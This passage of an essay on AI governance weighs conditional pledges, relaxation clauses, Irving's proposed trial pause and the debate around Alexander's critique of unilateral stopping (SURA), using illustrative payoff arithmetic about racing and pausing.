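Under the rewritten clause, if the assessors reported on 1 April, OpenAI would have to wait until 31 May. The rival could prevent the change by adding filters before then. If it didn't, OpenAI could drop only the precautions it didn't need to pass the tests in the annex.

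The new clause would be a poor deterrent. In the earlier example, the response had to come within two months to make a rival's lapse unprofitable, but under this clause it would take three. Most of the changes that make the clause hard to abuse also make it less threatening. That trade-off seems reasonable, because OpenAI's current wording is probably too uncertain to deter much. The new wording would still disappoint anyone who had expected unconditional restraint.

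### Holding back first

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposes that a developer pause first and make the length of the pause conditional. His November 2026 post describes a frontier company that announces it has stopped training its most advanced models, and perhaps also its smaller-scale research on making models more capable. Staff move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs, and training resumes if the pause doesn't lead others to pause. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else, and can adapt that definition later with other companies and governments.

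Irving disputes the idea that a conditional pledge is easier to get from a company than a real pause, even though the company gives up nothing until its rivals agree. To carry out the pledge, executives would have to act on ambiguous evidence, which he thinks companies tend not to do. They could begin a trial pause without any evidence about their rivals.

The trial would still need conditions at its end. A rival might stop large training runs but continue small experiments, or stop because a data centre was late, and someone would have to decide whether that counted as following the company's example. A company that wanted to resume could easily decide that it didn't. The trial would therefore need a fixed length, a definition of following and preferably an outside judge, much as a relaxation clause does.

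The threat to resume may also give the pausing company more influence than a permanent stop would. Suppose a rival would gain 5 a year if everyone paused, 2 if everyone raced, and 6 if it raced while the first company paused. If the first company stops for good, the rival does better by racing. But if the first company will resume after three months, racing earns the rival 6 for a quarter of the year and 2 for the rest. That averages 3, less than the 5 it would gain by pausing too. This works only if the rival believes the threat and prefers a general pause to a general race. A rival that valued a general pause at 1 would race anyway.

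In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) recommends a similar order of moves for countries. He proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the effort is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race anyway.

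Anthropic's six-week delay is an example of holding back before rivals do. It isn't a trial pause in Irving's sense, because its length depends on Anthropic's own progress and rivals' refusal to follow won't end it early.

Lifland also estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Other research at Anthropic continues while the training run waits. If his estimate is roughly right, the difference between Irving's two versions matters. Stopping only the big training runs might be a fairly small sacrifice, but it would show rivals less commitment and gain little time unless the company also stopped other capability research.

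### Stopping whatever rivals do

Some campaigners reject even the condition on resuming, so a company that accepted their position would have no condition to announce. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under his definition, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, companies that take the danger of misaligned AI seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, and their employees should quit. The definition also says that a country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects others to keep racing.

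Alexander favours a global pause but opposes SURA. As Mowshowitz summarises the argument, a global pause probably won't happen, and humanity's chances would then depend largely on the companies that care most about alignment. If those companies stop alone, less careful ones will lead. Alexander also thinks that SURA makes a global pause less likely, and that SURA makes sense only if one assumes, for example, that solving alignment during a race is nearly hopeless or that taking part in the race is wrong in itself.

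Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare in case a global pause fails, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that urging companies to stop interferes with that preparation. He thinks extreme versions of such pressure could, but reasonable ones would probably help even if no global pause followed. In his view, a company helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

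Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Alexander's fallback plan on more general moral grounds. In this plan, careful companies widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to become extremely dangerous, and use the time to make it safe. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) starts from the principle that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Every company can believe that it is the responsible one, and if each speeds up to stay ahead of the others, they create the race they all say they fear.

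*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply at length. He says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He opposes war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to give up, and he favours nuclear disarmament but wouldn't ask one country to disarm while its enemies kept their weapons.

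Pace answers with a different nuclear story, in which firing more than 100 weapons would cause human extinction. One country secretly builds enough to threaten everyone, and another builds its own stockpile to make the threat first. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the first country should reward the second or punish it too. The two stories differ in whether the second arsenal protects anyone. Alexander's argument holds only if a careful company's lead makes a catastrophe less likely, even after accounting for the danger of its own models and any acceleration it causes. Otherwise, the comparison with Ukraine fails, because Ukraine's army protects its people.

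Alexander's comparison with disarmament also applies much less well to a trial pause. A country that destroys its warheads may need years to rebuild them, but a developer that pauses training keeps its models, chips and staff. Alexander defines SURA as having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway", whereas under Irving's proposal the developer would resume training. Irving therefore accuses Alexander of arguing against a weak version of unilateral pausing. But a trial can use up a short lead, so Alexander's objection still has some force if the trial is long or the leading companies are close together.

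A trial pause that failed publicly could also make developers expect less restraint from their rivals. The developer in the earlier example holds back only if it expects at least half of its rivals to do so. After watching a pause that nobody joined, it might lower its estimate from 60% to 40% and stop holding back. A conditional pledge that nobody takes up reveals less, because every company can say it is still waiting for the others.
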